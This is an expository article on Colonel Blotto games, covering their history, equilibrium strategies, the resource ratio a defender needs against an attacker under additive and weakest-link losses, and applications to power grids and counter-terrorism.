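# Colonel Blotto games and the cost of defending many targets at once

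## What is a Colonel Blotto game?

A Colonel Blotto game is a contest in which two players simultaneously divide fixed resources among several targets. In the basic version, the player who commits more to a target wins it. A target, usually called a "battlefield" in the mathematical literature, is anything that one side can attack and the other can defend separately, such as a mountain pass, a website or a water plant. The game belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Researchers have applied it to military defence, election campaigns, advertising and computer security.

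Suppose one player defends and the other attacks. The attacker can concentrate all its resources on a single target. The defender has to commit before knowing which target that will be, so some of its resources will probably go to targets that aren't attacked. The size of this disadvantage depends on the number of targets, n. A convenient measure is the resource ratio, R, which is the defender's total resources divided by the attacker's. At R = 5, for example, the defender has five times as much as the attacker.

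### History

The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the game in 1921. According to *An algorithmic solution to the Blotto game using multi-marginal couplings* (2022), the same work introduced the notions of a strategy and a mixed strategy, which is why some historians treat the game as the starting point of modern game theory. Borel gave no general solution. In 1938 he and Jean Ville solved the case of three equally valuable targets and equal budgets, according to *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020). In their example, as Young (1978) describes it in *A Tactical Lobbying Game*, a defender had to hold three points against an aggressor with the same number of forces.

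The next advance came from Project RAND, a research programme for the US Air Force. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, Gross and Wagner (1950) had Colonel Blotto and "the enemy" send forces to a set of hills. They solved the game for two hills with forces of any size. For equal forces, they also solved it for three hills of any value and for larger numbers of equally valuable hills.

Colonel Blotto is older than the memorandum by Gross and Wagner, who often get the credit for naming him. Grometstein and Shoham (1989), in *Colonel Richard's Game*, traced him to a 1933 puzzle book by H. Phillips, who wrote as "Caliban". In that puzzle, the player sends four units against four fortresses, which three hostile units occupy in an unknown arrangement. By 1949 the statistician John Tukey was writing about Blotto as someone readers ought to know. The date of the puzzle is not quite settled, since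 Washburn (2014), in *Blotto Games*, puts the colonel's first appearance in 1924.

The game with unequal budgets and three or more targets was unsolved until 2006, when the economist Brian Roberson solved it for equally valuable targets. This case matters most to a defender trying to use superior resources to protect targets. The game is harder to solve when forces come only in whole units. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, found optimal strategies for every whole-number game with equal budgets, but most of the unequal cases remain open, according to *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025).

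### Budgets, allocations and equilibrium

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey for engineers, defines the game as follows. Two players, with budgets X and Y, choose their allocations simultaneously. An allocation is a list of n nonnegative amounts, one for each target, that add up to no more than the player's budget. Each player then collects the value of the targets they win, and because the total value is fixed, one player's gain is the other's loss.

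Unspent resources are worth nothing in this game, so neither side has a reason to spend less than its full budget. Some related models have no fixed budget and let each side spend as much as it likes, at a cost, so spending is limited by how much a win is worth. A finding from those models that a defender must *value* a target five times as highly as the attacker does therefore doesn't mean that the defender must *have* five times the resources.

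A player can choose one fixed allocation, called a pure strategy, or use a mixed strategy, which selects an allocation at random with set probabilities. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a defender who plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium result on average, whatever the attacker does. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the attacker does not see which allocation was selected.

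### Three targets, equal budgets

Suppose each side has 90 units to divide as finely as it likes among three targets of equal value. The obvious plan for the defender is to put 30 units at each. An attacker who guesses this sends nothing to the first target and 45 units to each of the others, and takes those two.

Favouring one target doesn't help. Against a defence of (50, 30, 10), the attacker sends (0, 55, 35) and again takes two. The attacker can beat any fixed allocation this way, by abandoning a target where the defender has placed units, matching the defender at the other two, and splitting the units saved between them. The attacker's plan has the same weakness, because a defender who expected (0, 45, 45) could send (22, 0, 68) and hold two targets. No pair of fixed allocations is an equilibrium, because the players can't both win two of the three targets, and any player who wins fewer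 than two would gain by switching.

Both sides therefore have to randomise, and the right way to do it is surprisingly simple to state. The defender should arrange things so that the force at each target, looked at on its own, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 60. The average is then 30 per target, which fits the budget. An attacker who sends y units to a target wins it with probability y/60, and any units beyond 60 go to waste. Over the three targets, the attacker's expected number of wins is therefore at most

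$$\frac{y_1+y_2+y_3}{60}=\frac{90}{60}=1.5.$$

Each attacking unit now adds the same one-in-sixty chance of winning any target it is sent to, up to 60 units per target, so the attacker has no weak spot to exploit. The attack of (0, 45, 45), which was effective against the even split, now wins 1.5 targets on average, the same as an attack of (30, 30, 30). Putting all 90 units on one target is worse because it wins only that target. The attacker can also guarantee an average of 1.5 targets by using the same mixed strategy, so it is an equilibrium for both sides to use it.

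The three amounts must always add up to 90, so the defender cannot draw three separate random numbers. Gross and Wagner solved this problem by inscribing a circle in an equilateral triangle and building a hemispherical dome on the circle. The defender picks a random point on the dome's surface, projects it straight down onto the triangle, and divides the forces in proportion to the projected point's distances from the three sides. Those distances always add up to the triangle's height, and a well-known property of spheres makes each distance equally likely to be anything from zero to the circle's diameter. The diameter is two-thirds of the height, so each target gets between nothing and two-thirds of the budget.

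Many other methods give the same result. In *Two notes on the blotto game*, Weinstein found one that is simpler to describe than the classic examples. A similar method needs only one random number. A player draws u between 0 and 60 and sends u units to the first target. The second target gets u + 30 units if u is below 30, and u − 30 otherwise. The third gets whatever is left. A draw of 10 gives (10, 40, 40), and a draw of 25 gives (25, 55, 10). Over many draws, each target's share is spread evenly from 0 to 60, as required.

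### Winning a target and losing one

So far, the larger force at each target has always won it. This is one possible contest rule, which is the function that turns the two sides' commitments at a target into each side's chance of winning it. Kovenock and Roberson (2010) concentrate on two such rules in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*.

Under an auction contest, the side that commits more resources to a target wins it for certain, however small the margin. Under a lottery contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources committed at the target, as in a raffle. Under either rule, the loser's resources are gone as well as the winner's. If the defender has 60 units at a target and the attacker sends 30, the defender holds it for certain in an auction contest and has a two-in-three chance of holding it in a lottery contest.

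The auction contest suits conflicts in which luck plays little part. One extra unit can turn a certain loss into a certain win, so an opponent who knows the allocation can exploit it with few extra units. This is why randomising mattered so much in the three-target example. In a lottery contest, an extra unit only improves the chance of winning. Kovenock and Roberson find that players in lottery contests can generally settle on a fixed allocation, though some goals still require randomising.

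A second choice is how losing a target affects the defender. With additive losses, the defender's total loss is the sum of the values of the targets it loses. A retailer with ten shops is roughly in this position, since a burglary at one shop takes only that shop's stock and the other nine open as usual. In a weakest-link defence, the defender fails if it loses any one target. A town behind a sea dyke is an example, since a gap in one section floods the town even if the others hold.

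The goal can matter more than the budgets. Young points out that with three targets and equal budgets, it makes essentially no difference whether the attacker wants as many targets as possible or just a majority, because, ties aside, each side always wins one or two. Young also considers a player who needs all three. With equal budgets, that player can avoid losing a target only by matching the opponent's allocation exactly, and the chance of an exact match is zero if the opponent randomises over a continuous range. The 90 units that hold half the targets on average under additive losses therefore leave a weakest-link defence with a breach probability (the chance that the attacker wins at least one target) of 1.

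### Why certainty costs n times as much

To rule out a breach at any of n targets in an auction contest, the defender needs n times the attacker's total, or R = n. The attacker can put all 90 units on any one target, so the defender needs 90 units at every target (counting a tie as a successful defence). That comes to 270 units for three targets and 9,000 for a hundred. At least 8,910 of those 9,000 will not be matched by an attacking unit.

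To be sure of holding all n targets, the defender needs at least n times the attacker's total. With any less, at least one target must have fewer forces than the attacker can send. An attacker who picks a target at random and sends everything there then has at least a one-in-n chance of a breach, however the defender randomises its allocation, and other strategies may give the attacker a much higher chance. Kovenock and Roberson note that a defender with at least n times the attacker's total can use a fixed allocation and win every target, but that when the defender's total is between one and n times the attacker's, the game has no equilibrium in fixed allocations and both sides have to randomise.

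The argument depends on the auction contest. In a lottery contest, a defender who matches the attacker's 90 units at a target has only an even chance of holding it, so even n times the attacker's total doesn't guarantee a successful defense.

The defender needs the n-to-1 ratio only if it must lose nothing at all. Suppose there are a hundred targets and the defender has 900 units against the attacker's 90, so that R is 10 and not 100. If the defender spreads its units evenly, each target gets 9. The attacker needs more than 9 units to win a target, so it can win nine at most. A retailer with a hundred shops might well accept that, although randomising would cut the expected loss further. The same allocation would make a flood certain for a town behind a dyke of a hundred sections, because a single breach is enough to flood it.

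### What the basic game leaves out

In the basic game, both sides place their forces once and cannot move them afterwards. Many real defenders can shift guards or repair crews once they see where an attack is coming, so they may not need a full garrison at every target. The simplest version also gives every target the same value, although Gross and Wagner already allowed values to differ.

The game also assumes that resources at one target have no effect at the others. That is reasonable for soldiers on separate hills but much less so for software, where one patch can protect every machine that runs the same program. Kovenock and Roberson examine this kind of defence as "infrastructure investment", a single outlay that raises the level of force at all targets together. An attacker may have the same advantage if one method of attack works in many places.

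Finally, each player knows both budgets and what the targets are worth, and neither sees the other's allocation before choosing. The game doesn't cover an attacker who has scouted the defences or a defender who can hide their strength. Paarporn and Marden list research on versions with incomplete information, sequential moves, networks of connected targets, several types of resource, and more than two players.

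Any of these changes, like the choice of contest rule and goal, can alter the resource ratio a defender needs. In an auction contest, a defender who insists on losing nothing needs R to rise in proportion to n. The open question is how fast, if at all, R must rise for defenders who can tolerate some losses or risk, or whose situation differs from the basic game.

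## What does a resource advantage buy when losses add up?

A defender of n targets who can accept some losses needs far less than n times the attacker's resources. In an auction contest with additive losses and equally valuable targets, a defender with R times the attacker's resources loses an average of 1/(2R) of the targets, provided that R is at least 1 and there are at least 2R targets. With four times the attacker's resources, the defender loses 12.5% of the targets on average, whether there are ten or a thousand. The formula comes from Roberson's 2006 solution of the game with unequal budgets.

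### Ten targets, four times the resources

Suppose there are ten targets, and the defender has 400 units against the attacker's 100. As in the three-target game with equal budgets, the defender should make the force at each target equally likely to be anything between zero and twice the average. The average is 40 units per target, so the force ranges from 0 to 80. An attacker who sends y units to a target wins it with probability y/80, and any units beyond 80 are wasted. However the attacker divides its 100 units, it wins at most 100/80 = 1.25 targets on average, or 12.5% of them.

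The attacker has a strategy that guarantees it the same 1.25. It leaves each target alone with probability 3/4, and otherwise sends an amount equally likely to be anything between 0 and 80. That averages 10 units per target, which fits its budget. Against this strategy, the defender holds a target with probability 3/4 by posting any force there at all, and each unit posted adds another 1/320 to the chance, up to 80 units. Over ten targets, the number the defender can expect to hold is at most

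$$10\times\frac{3}{4}+\frac{400}{320}=8.75.$$

The defender can't lose fewer than 1.25 targets on average against this attack, and the attacker can't win more than 1.25 against this defence, so neither side gains by changing its strategy. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give a short proof along these lines for general budgets. If the defender has D units and the attacker has A, both sides' forces at a target range from 0 to 2D/n, and the attacker skips each target with probability 1 − A/D. The share of targets lost is then

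$$\frac{1}{n}\times\frac{A}{2D/n}=\frac{A}{2D}=\frac{1}{2R}.$$

The share of targets the attacker wins does not depend on how many there are. Doubling the number of targets halves the defender's average force at each one, so each attacking unit wins twice as many, which is the same share of the new total.

This describes each target separately, but each side must also draw ten amounts that add up to its budget. The defender can sort the targets into five pairs. In each pair, one target gets a random amount u between 0 and 80 and the other gets 80 − u, so the five pairs use 400 units in all. Knowing the pairs would not help an attacker, because with additive losses the average loss depends only on how likely each amount is at each target.

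The attacker's draw is a little harder. One method starts with a coin toss. On heads, the attacker picks two targets at random, draws u between 20 and 80, and sends them u and 100 − u units. On tails, it picks three at random, draws t between 0 and 20, and sends them t, 20 + 3t and 80 − 4t units. For example, t = 5 gives 5, 35 and 60. Over many draws, each target is attacked a quarter of the time, and every attack size from 0 to 80 is equally likely. Bichler and Ghosh show how to build such draws for any number of targets by reducing the problem to at most four random amounts.

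### Why the attacker abandons most targets

The attacker does much better by ignoring three-quarters of the targets than by spreading out, even though any target might be weakly held. If it sent every target a random amount between 0 and 20, the defender could post 20 units everywhere, win all ten targets (counting ties as successful defences) and still have half its budget left.

The attacker can fight on equal terms in a few places by concentrating its force. It attacks a quarter of the targets on average, and at each of those its force is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80, as is the defender's. It therefore wins half of them, or 12.5% of all targets. The attacker has to choose its targets at random, because a defender who knew which ones were safe would move their guards elsewhere.

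Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's approach "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger side's "stochastic complete coverage", because the stronger side sends a random but positive amount to every target. A target that the defender regularly left empty would fall to the smallest attack.

Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, explain the pattern by comparing each target to an all-pay auction, in which the loser also pays its bid. A unit sent to one target is unavailable for the others, and this matters more to the attacker, who has fewer units. The attacker therefore behaves like a bidder who values the prize less. In the ten-target example, the equivalent auction has a prize worth 80 units to the attacker and 320 to the defender, and the lower-value bidder stays out with probability 1 − 80/320, or 3/4. These implied values come entirely from the budgets,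 since both sides place the same value on each target in the game itself.

### How the loss falls as the advantage grows

The table gives the average share of targets lost when both sides play their equilibrium strategies.

| Resource ratio, R | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 4% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
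| 10 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 80 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.625% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For most of the table, doubling the defender's resources halves the loss. Each doubling saves fewer targets than the last. Going from R = 1 to R = 2 saves a quarter of all the targets, while going from 4 to 8 saves about a sixteenth when there are many targets. A defender needs ten times the attacker's resources to hold the average loss to 5%, and fifty times to hold it to 1%, as long as there are at least a hundred targets.

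Much of this comes from randomising. In the earlier case of a hundred targets and R = 10, a defender who spread its forces evenly could lose nine targets, while one who randomises loses five on average. With many targets, a defender who spreads its forces evenly can lose nearly 1/R of them, so randomising helps about as much as doubling the budget.

The simple formula stops working when R passes n/2. Up to that point, the attacker sometimes sends as many as 2D/n units to a single target. With ten targets, 800 units for the defender and 100 for the attacker, that would mean attacks of up to 160 units, more than the attacker has. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) describes a weaker side that concentrates on ever smaller random groups of targets as its relative budget shrinks, until it can't make the group any smaller.

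For values of R between n/2 and n − 1, the attacker can pick two targets at random and split its whole budget between them at a random point. The defender now has enough to give some targets a full garrison, equal to everything the attacker has. In the example with 800 units, each target has a full garrison of 100 with probability 0.6, and otherwise gets a random amount between 0 and 100. The average share lost is

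$$\frac{2}{n}-\frac{2R}{n^2},$$

which comes to 4% here, compared with the 6.25% that the simpler formula would give. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected his original statement of this case. The attacker's distribution of force at each target is the only one possible in equilibrium, but the proof doesn't rule out other distributions for the defender. The correction left the average losses unchanged.

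Once R is above n − 1, the defender can fully garrison every target but one. With 960 units against 100, it can post 100 at nine targets and 60 at the tenth, chosen at random. The attacker wins only if it guesses which target is weak, and it can't attack two because it needs more than 60 units for each. The attacker therefore has a one-in-ten chance of winning one target out of ten, so the defender's average loss is 1%. The loss is the same for any defending budget from 950 up to just under 1,000. Between 900 and 950 units, it falls from 2% to 1% in a series of steps, which Paarporn and Marden note is infinite. At 1,000 units, the full n-fold advantage, the loss drops to zero.

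### A constant share is not a constant number

The 12.5% loss at R = 4 means losing 1.25 targets out of ten, or 125 out of a thousand. If a company divides the same stock among more warehouses, its expected loss stays the same. If it opens new warehouses with new stock and keeps R at 4, its expected loss grows with the total value of its stock.

A defender needs a much larger resource advantage to limit the *number* of targets lost than to limit the share. An average loss of one target is a share of 1/n, which requires a resource ratio of n/2, or five for ten targets and five hundred for a thousand. To reduce the average loss from one target to zero, the defender must double that ratio to n.

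A badly outmatched attacker has a reason to create more targets. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality*, Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) study a game in which either side can add targets before both allocate their forces. Only the weaker side ever adds them, and it does so once the gap in resources exceeds a threshold. The formulas above suggest why. At R = 8, an attacker facing ten targets wins 4% of them on average. With sixteen targets it wins 6.25%, because the defender no longer has the forces for full garrisons. Adding targets beyond sixteen doesn't raise the share further.

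Roberson and Kvasov solve another version of the game, in which both sides keep what they don't spend. Even a defender with a large budget may then not want to use all of it. Suppose each target in the ten-target example is worth 80 units to either side. The defender spends only 200 of its 400 units and loses 2.5 targets on average. Spending the other 200 would save 1.25 targets, worth only 100 units. The defender owns four times the attacker's resources but spends only twice as much as the attacker, so the resource ratio alone doesn't determine its losses here.

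### Budgets that hold only on average

Colonel Blotto games are hard to solve in large part because every allocation must fit the budget. In the General Lotto game, each side's total allocation has to stay within budget only on average. An attacker with a budget of 100 units may send 200 half the time and nothing the other half.

This makes the game much easier to solve because the players can treat each target separately, drawing the force there independently without worrying about the total on any particular draw. That doesn't work with a fixed budget, as the three-target game showed. Bichler and Ghosh point out that a total that averages 400 and never exceeds it must be exactly 400 every time, so the amounts at different targets have to be linked.

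In the General Lotto game with equal values, a defender with R times the attacker's budget loses an average of 1/(2R) of the targets when R is at least 1, however many targets there are. When R is less than 1, the defender holds an average of R/2 of them, so a defender with half the attacker's budget holds a quarter of the targets on average. The ordinary Blotto game has exactly the same solution at each target when the weaker side's budget is more than 2/n of the stronger side's, where n is the number of targets. At exactly 2/n, the average losses in the two games are still equal. Below 2/n, the solutions differ because players can't coordinate the General Lotto amounts across targets so that they always add up to a fixed budget.

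Paarporn and Marden describe the General Lotto game as an accurate approximation for ten or more targets, but that holds only while the budgets aren't too unequal. With ten targets and R = 8, the Lotto game gives an average loss of 6.25%, compared with 4% in the ordinary game. At R = 10, the Lotto game still gives 5%, although a defender facing a fixed attacking budget would lose nothing. With a thousand targets, the two games agree for any advantage up to 500 to 1.

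The gap at high resource ratios arises because the attacker in the General Lotto game can hold back most of the time and occasionally send more than any garrison can withstand. No advantage is large enough to reduce the defender's average loss to zero. An attacker who can save up for a rare large assault is in a similar position, so a defender with n times the attacker's *average* spending is not guaranteed to hold every target.

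### When resources come in whole units

Some resources, such as patrol boats and guards, come only in whole units. Hart approached this version of the Blotto game by first ignoring which target gets which amount. When all the targets are equally valuable, a player can choose a list of amounts and assign them to targets at random, so only how often each amount appears matters. This links the Blotto game to a General Lotto game in whole units, which is easier to solve. If both players can turn their optimal General Lotto strategies into lists that add up to their budgets, those lists also solve the Blotto game.

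Hart's method solved games with equal budgets and some with close budgets. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* extends the results to much larger differences. For example, with ten targets and 400 units for the stronger side, the game is now solved if the weaker side has at least 78 units or at most 40. The stronger side can post 40 units at every target, so a weaker side with 39 or fewer loses everywhere, and one with exactly 40 can at best tie at one target.

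The cases from 41 to 77 units remain open. Their resource ratios are between about 5 and 10, or roughly n/2 to n. This is also the range where the simple formula fails for divisible resources. Six small games with three targets are also unsolved, including one with seven units against five.

A computer can solve a game in whole units by listing the possible allocations, but Bichler and Ghosh show that the resulting equilibrium can be a poor approximation for divisible resources, however small the units are. A whole-unit strategy puts positive probability on particular amounts, so an opponent who can send slightly more than one of those amounts wins where they would have tied. In one of their examples, with two targets, a player facing an exact whole-unit equilibrium can gain a twelfth of the total value at stake by sending amounts between the units. They therefore compute approximate equilibria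 for the divisible game directly, with a method that works for any pair of budgets and any set of target values shared by both sides.

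## How much more is needed when one loss is fatal?

If losing any one target means failure, a defender needs resources roughly in proportion to the number of targets, even if it accepts a small chance of failure. With additive losses, a defender with ten times the attacker's resources can hold its average loss to 5%, whether it has a hundred targets or a thousand. A weakest-link defence of a hundred targets with the same advantage still has at least a 90% chance of being breached.

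The term "weakest link" comes from economics. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a shared good, such as flood protection, is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link was a circular island ringed by dykes, where whoever builds the lowest dyke sets the level of protection for everyone. In a best-shot defence, the defender succeeds if it holds at least one target in a group. For example, a hospital with several generators has power as long as one of them works.

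### Fixed budgets

In an auction contest with fixed budgets, an attacker who sends everything to one random target wins it unless the defender has a full garrison there. The defender can afford ⌊R⌋ full garrisons, where ⌊R⌋ is R rounded down, so the breach probability is at least

$$1-\frac{\lfloor R\rfloor}{n}.$$

With a hundred targets, a defender who wants a breach probability of 5% therefore needs at least 95 times the attacker's resources. With ten targets, anything less than R = 10 leaves a breach probability of at least 10%, so a defender who would accept 5% still needs R = 10, which reduces the probability to zero.

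The true figure can be much higher than this bound. Suppose a defender with 180 units faces an attacker with 90, and there are three targets, so the bound is one-third. The defender might try to achieve it by posting 90 units at each of two random targets and leaving the third empty. This works if the attacker sends all 90 units to one target, but an attacker who sends 30 units to each will take the empty target every time.

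A better plan is to post 90 units at one random target and 45 at each of the others. The attacker now needs more than 45 units to win at any target, and it has enough to do so at only one. It fails if it chooses the target with 90. The breach probability is two-thirds, twice the bound.

No defence can improve on two-thirds. Suppose the attacker picks two of the three targets at random and divides its 90 units between them, with every split equally likely. Unless the defender wastes units by posting more than 90 somewhere, any two targets have at least 90 units between them, so the attacker can't win both. If a target in the chosen pair has d units, the attacker wins it with probability (90 − d)/90. Each target is in the pair two times out of three, so the breach probability is

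$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{(90-d_1)+(90-d_2)+(90-d_3)}{90}=\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{270-180}{90}=\frac{2}{3},$$

however the defender divides its 180 units.

The bound is exact when the defender has almost enough units to garrison every target fully. In the earlier example, where 960 units defended ten targets against 100, the attacker could win only by guessing which target was weak, a one-in-ten chance. *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count* describes a similar plan for two castles, in which a coin toss decides which castle gets a full garrison and which gets at least half of one. This requires 1.5 times the attacker's forces and gives a breach probability of one-half, which matches the bound.

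### When each side chooses how much to spend

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, replace the fixed budgets with costs. Each unit of force costs either side one unit of money, and both sides pay for what they send, whether they win or lose. The attacker gains a value $v_A$ if it wins at least one target, and the defender gains $v_D$ if it holds them all. The defender's relative strength is

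$$\alpha=\frac{v_D}{v_A\times\text{exposure}}.$$

Exposure measures how many ways there are to bring the system down. If every target is essential, it equals n. At the threshold, α = 1, the defender values success n times as highly as the attacker does.

In the equilibrium Kovenock and Roberson find above the threshold, the defender draws a single amount uniformly between 0 and $v_A$ and posts that amount at every target. The attacker does nothing with probability 1 − 1/α. Otherwise it picks one target at random and sends it an amount drawn uniformly from the same range.

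Below the threshold, the attacker always attacks, but with probability 1 − α the defender leaves every target empty because it doesn't value success enough to compete at all n targets. When either side sends force, it sends at most $\alpha v_A$ to any target.

The attacker strikes only one target because the defender posts the same amount at every target. Suppose $v_A$ is 100. An attack with 60 units succeeds 60% of the time, since the defender's level is below 60 that often. If the attacker also sends 40 units to a second target, those units win only when the level is below 40, but then the first attack has already succeeded, so the extra 40 units are wasted. Matching the levels across targets doesn't require more force on average, because the defender's average total depends only on the average force at each target.

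Other defences can also be part of an equilibrium, including one that draws a separate amount for each target. Kovenock and Roberson prove that when every target is essential, the attacker strikes at most one target in every equilibrium. People playing the attacker in a laboratory struck at most one more than 80% of the time. Clark and Konrad found that under a lottery contest, the attacker should instead strike every target.

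A defender with a fixed budget can't copy this strategy. If it split its whole budget equally among the targets, each would get the same amount every time, and the attacker would know exactly how much force to send.

### The breach probability

Above the threshold, the attacker attacks with probability 1/α. Both sides draw their force from the same range, so an attack succeeds half the time. With n essential targets, the breach probability is therefore

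$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{n\,v_A}{2\,v_D}.$$

At the threshold, the attacker's chance of success is 50%. To reduce it to 5%, the defender must value success 100 times as highly as the attacker does if there are ten targets, and 1,000 times as highly if there are a hundred.

These are ratios of stakes, not of budgets. A ratio of 100 means that the defender would lose a hundred times what the attacker would gain from a breach. If $v_A$ is 100 and there are ten targets, an attack uses 50 units on average and the defence uses 500, only ten times as much.

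Once the defender is above the threshold, valuing success more highly changes the attacker's behaviour but not the defence. With ten targets and a value ratio of 10, the attacker always attacks. With a ratio of 100, it attacks one time in ten, and half of those attacks still succeed.

This is because attacks must be just common enough to make the defender willing to randomise. Suppose $v_D$ is 10,000. Posting one more unit at each of the ten targets costs the defender 10 and defeats another 1% of attacks. If attacks come one time in ten, that adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of holding everything, which is also worth 10. If attacks were more common, the defender would keep adding units until it had 100 at every target, and the attacker would no longer gain by attacking.

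So the 5% figure is not a guarantee. The attacker breaks even on every attack in this equilibrium. If it had some reason to attack every time, it would succeed far more than 5% of the time, and if it sent 100 units each time, it would almost always win.

A cautious defender can avoid this by always posting 100 units at each of the ten targets, which costs 1,000. The random defence costs only 500 on average, but its 5% chance of losing 10,000 adds an expected loss of 500, so the two plans have the same expected cost. The cautious plan holds every target as long as the attacker won't spend more on a success than it is worth to them and the defender has judged that worth correctly.

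The cost of force matters as well as the value of winning. Kovenock and Roberson note that a side with cheaper units can be treated as one that values success more. If the attacker pays half as much per unit, the defender needs twice the value ratio. In *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009) study an attacker with a cheap method that comes only in whole units, such as suicide attacks. Suppose each attack costs 20 and delivers 60 units of force. An attacker who values success at 100 can then afford 300 units, instead of 100 at a cost of 1 each. With ten targets, the threshold value ratio rises from 10 to 30.

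### Budgets that hold only on average

Paarporn and Marden give a General Lotto version of the weakest-link game. Once R is at least n, the breach probability is n/(2R). The defender does as well as it would with additive losses against an attacker who had n times the budget. (Paarporn and Marden call the attacker's aim "best-shot", since it needs to win only one target. Here the term always refers to the defender's aim.)

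This is the same formula as before, with the ratio of average budgets in place of the ratio of values. The two agree because, above the threshold in Kovenock and Roberson's model, the ratio of average spending equals the ratio of values. In the example with ten targets and a value ratio of 100, the defender spends 500 on average. The attacker spends nothing nine times in ten and an average of 50 the rest of the time, so its overall average is 5.

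The table gives the breach probability for ten essential targets.

| Defender's advantage | Fixed budgets | Average budgets | Values placed on success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 to 1 | at least 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 to 1 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 to 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% |

A defender with ten times the attacker's budget wins for certain if both budgets are fixed, but has only an even chance if the budgets are limits on average spending. Someone planning a real defence therefore needs to know whether the attacker has a hard limit on what it can send at once.

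### Redundancy

Backups reduce exposure. Kovenock and Roberson consider networks that contain best-shot groups as well as essential targets. To bring the system down through a best-shot group, the attacker must win every target in it. A group of m targets adds only 1/m to exposure.

In a group of five, with $v_A$ again at 100, the defender picks one target at random, posts between 0 and 20 units there, and leaves the other four empty. The attacker doesn't know which target is guarded, so it has to send enough force to all five, which takes 100 units in total to beat a guard of 20. With a single essential target, the defender would have to post up to 100 units to make the attacker send that much.

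Kovenock and Roberson's own example is a line of five stages, all of which must work. Three of the stages have two essential targets each, and the other two have five interchangeable targets each. That makes 16 targets, but the exposure is only

$$6+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5}=6.4.$$

To keep the breach probability at 5%, the defender needs a value ratio of 64. If all 16 targets were essential, it would need a ratio of 160. The six essential targets receive about 94% of the attacks, although they make up just over a third of the network.

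The first backup is the most valuable. If the defender adds one spare for each of the six essential targets, the exposure falls to 3.4 and the required value ratio to 34. If the defender instead adds three spares to each of the two groups that already have five targets, the ratio falls only to 62.5. The model leaves out the cost of building spares and assumes the attacker has to defeat each one separately.

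A defender can also duplicate an entire chain. Paarporn and Marden describe a network with three separate paths of four points each, where the defender must hold every point on at least one path. Kovenock and Roberson's theorem covers this case if the players swap roles, since the attacker must win at least one point on every path. The breach probability is the same as for a line of four stages with three interchangeable targets in each. Both networks have an effective exposure of 4/3, and the defender needs a value ratio of about 13 for a breach probability of 5%. If all twelve points were essential, the defender would need a ratio of 120.

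The line with three interchangeable components per stage withstands accidents better than the three separate paths, but it loses that advantage against an attacker who chooses where to strike. If each component fails independently 10% of the time, the line fails about 0.4% of the time, while all three separate paths fail together about 4% of the time. The line fails less often because any working component at one stage can be combined with any working component at the next.

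### Surviving any single loss

The "N−1" rule for power companies requires a grid to keep running after the loss of any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. A grid that meets the rule is no longer a weakest-link defence, at least for the first loss.

A grid's backups are rarely separate groups like those in Kovenock and Roberson's model, because one line may support several others. But with fixed budgets, the rule can halve the resources the defender needs. Suppose a grid of n components survives any single loss but fails if it loses any two. The attacker has to win two components, and it can't send more than half its budget to each of them. The defender can therefore rule out failure by posting resources equal to half the attacker's budget at every component, which takes R = n/2 instead of R = n. For a grid of a hundred components, that is fifty times the attacker's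 resources instead of a hundred.

More generally, a system that survives any k losses can be certain of surviving an attack if

$$R\geq\frac{n}{k+1}.$$

The required advantage still grows in proportion to n if k stays fixed, but it need not grow if k increases with n. A system of 100 targets that can lose any nine and a system of 1,000 that can lose any 99 both need R = 10. Dividing a system into more parts therefore doesn't hurt the defender if the system can do without the same proportion of them.

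The N−1 rule gives less protection against an attacker than against accidents. After an accident, operators usually have time to reroute power before anything else fails, but an attacker can plan two strikes for the same minute.

### When is one loss really fatal?

The weakest-link model fits some physical systems well, such as a single pipeline with no alternative route. It also fits some kinds of screening. Arce and colleagues give the example of Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in 1988. The bag containing the bomb had entered the airline system in Malta, so careful screening at other airports did not prevent the attack.

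The case for applying the weakest-link model to a whole country's defence against terrorism is more political. After the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying, it said in a statement, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, argue that voters often judge a government by whether it stops every attack. The Spanish government was the favourite to win the March 2004 election but lost it three days after the Madrid train bombings.

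In their earlier paper, Arce and colleagues cite research which found that a single terrorist attack makes a change of cabinet more likely, and they call this "one strike and you're out". The phrase overstates the evidence, because the same research found that more severe attacks raise the likelihood further. If one successful attack were already a total defeat for the government, severity would make no difference. It might be better to describe the government as suffering a large loss from the first attack and further losses as the damage grows.

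The attacker's goal can also differ from the one in the model, where the attacker gains nothing from a second success and so has no reason to strike twice. The September 11 hijackers struck both the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. Groups that want casualties or publicity presumably do value a second success, and a defender who expects only one attack at a time could be badly prepared for them.

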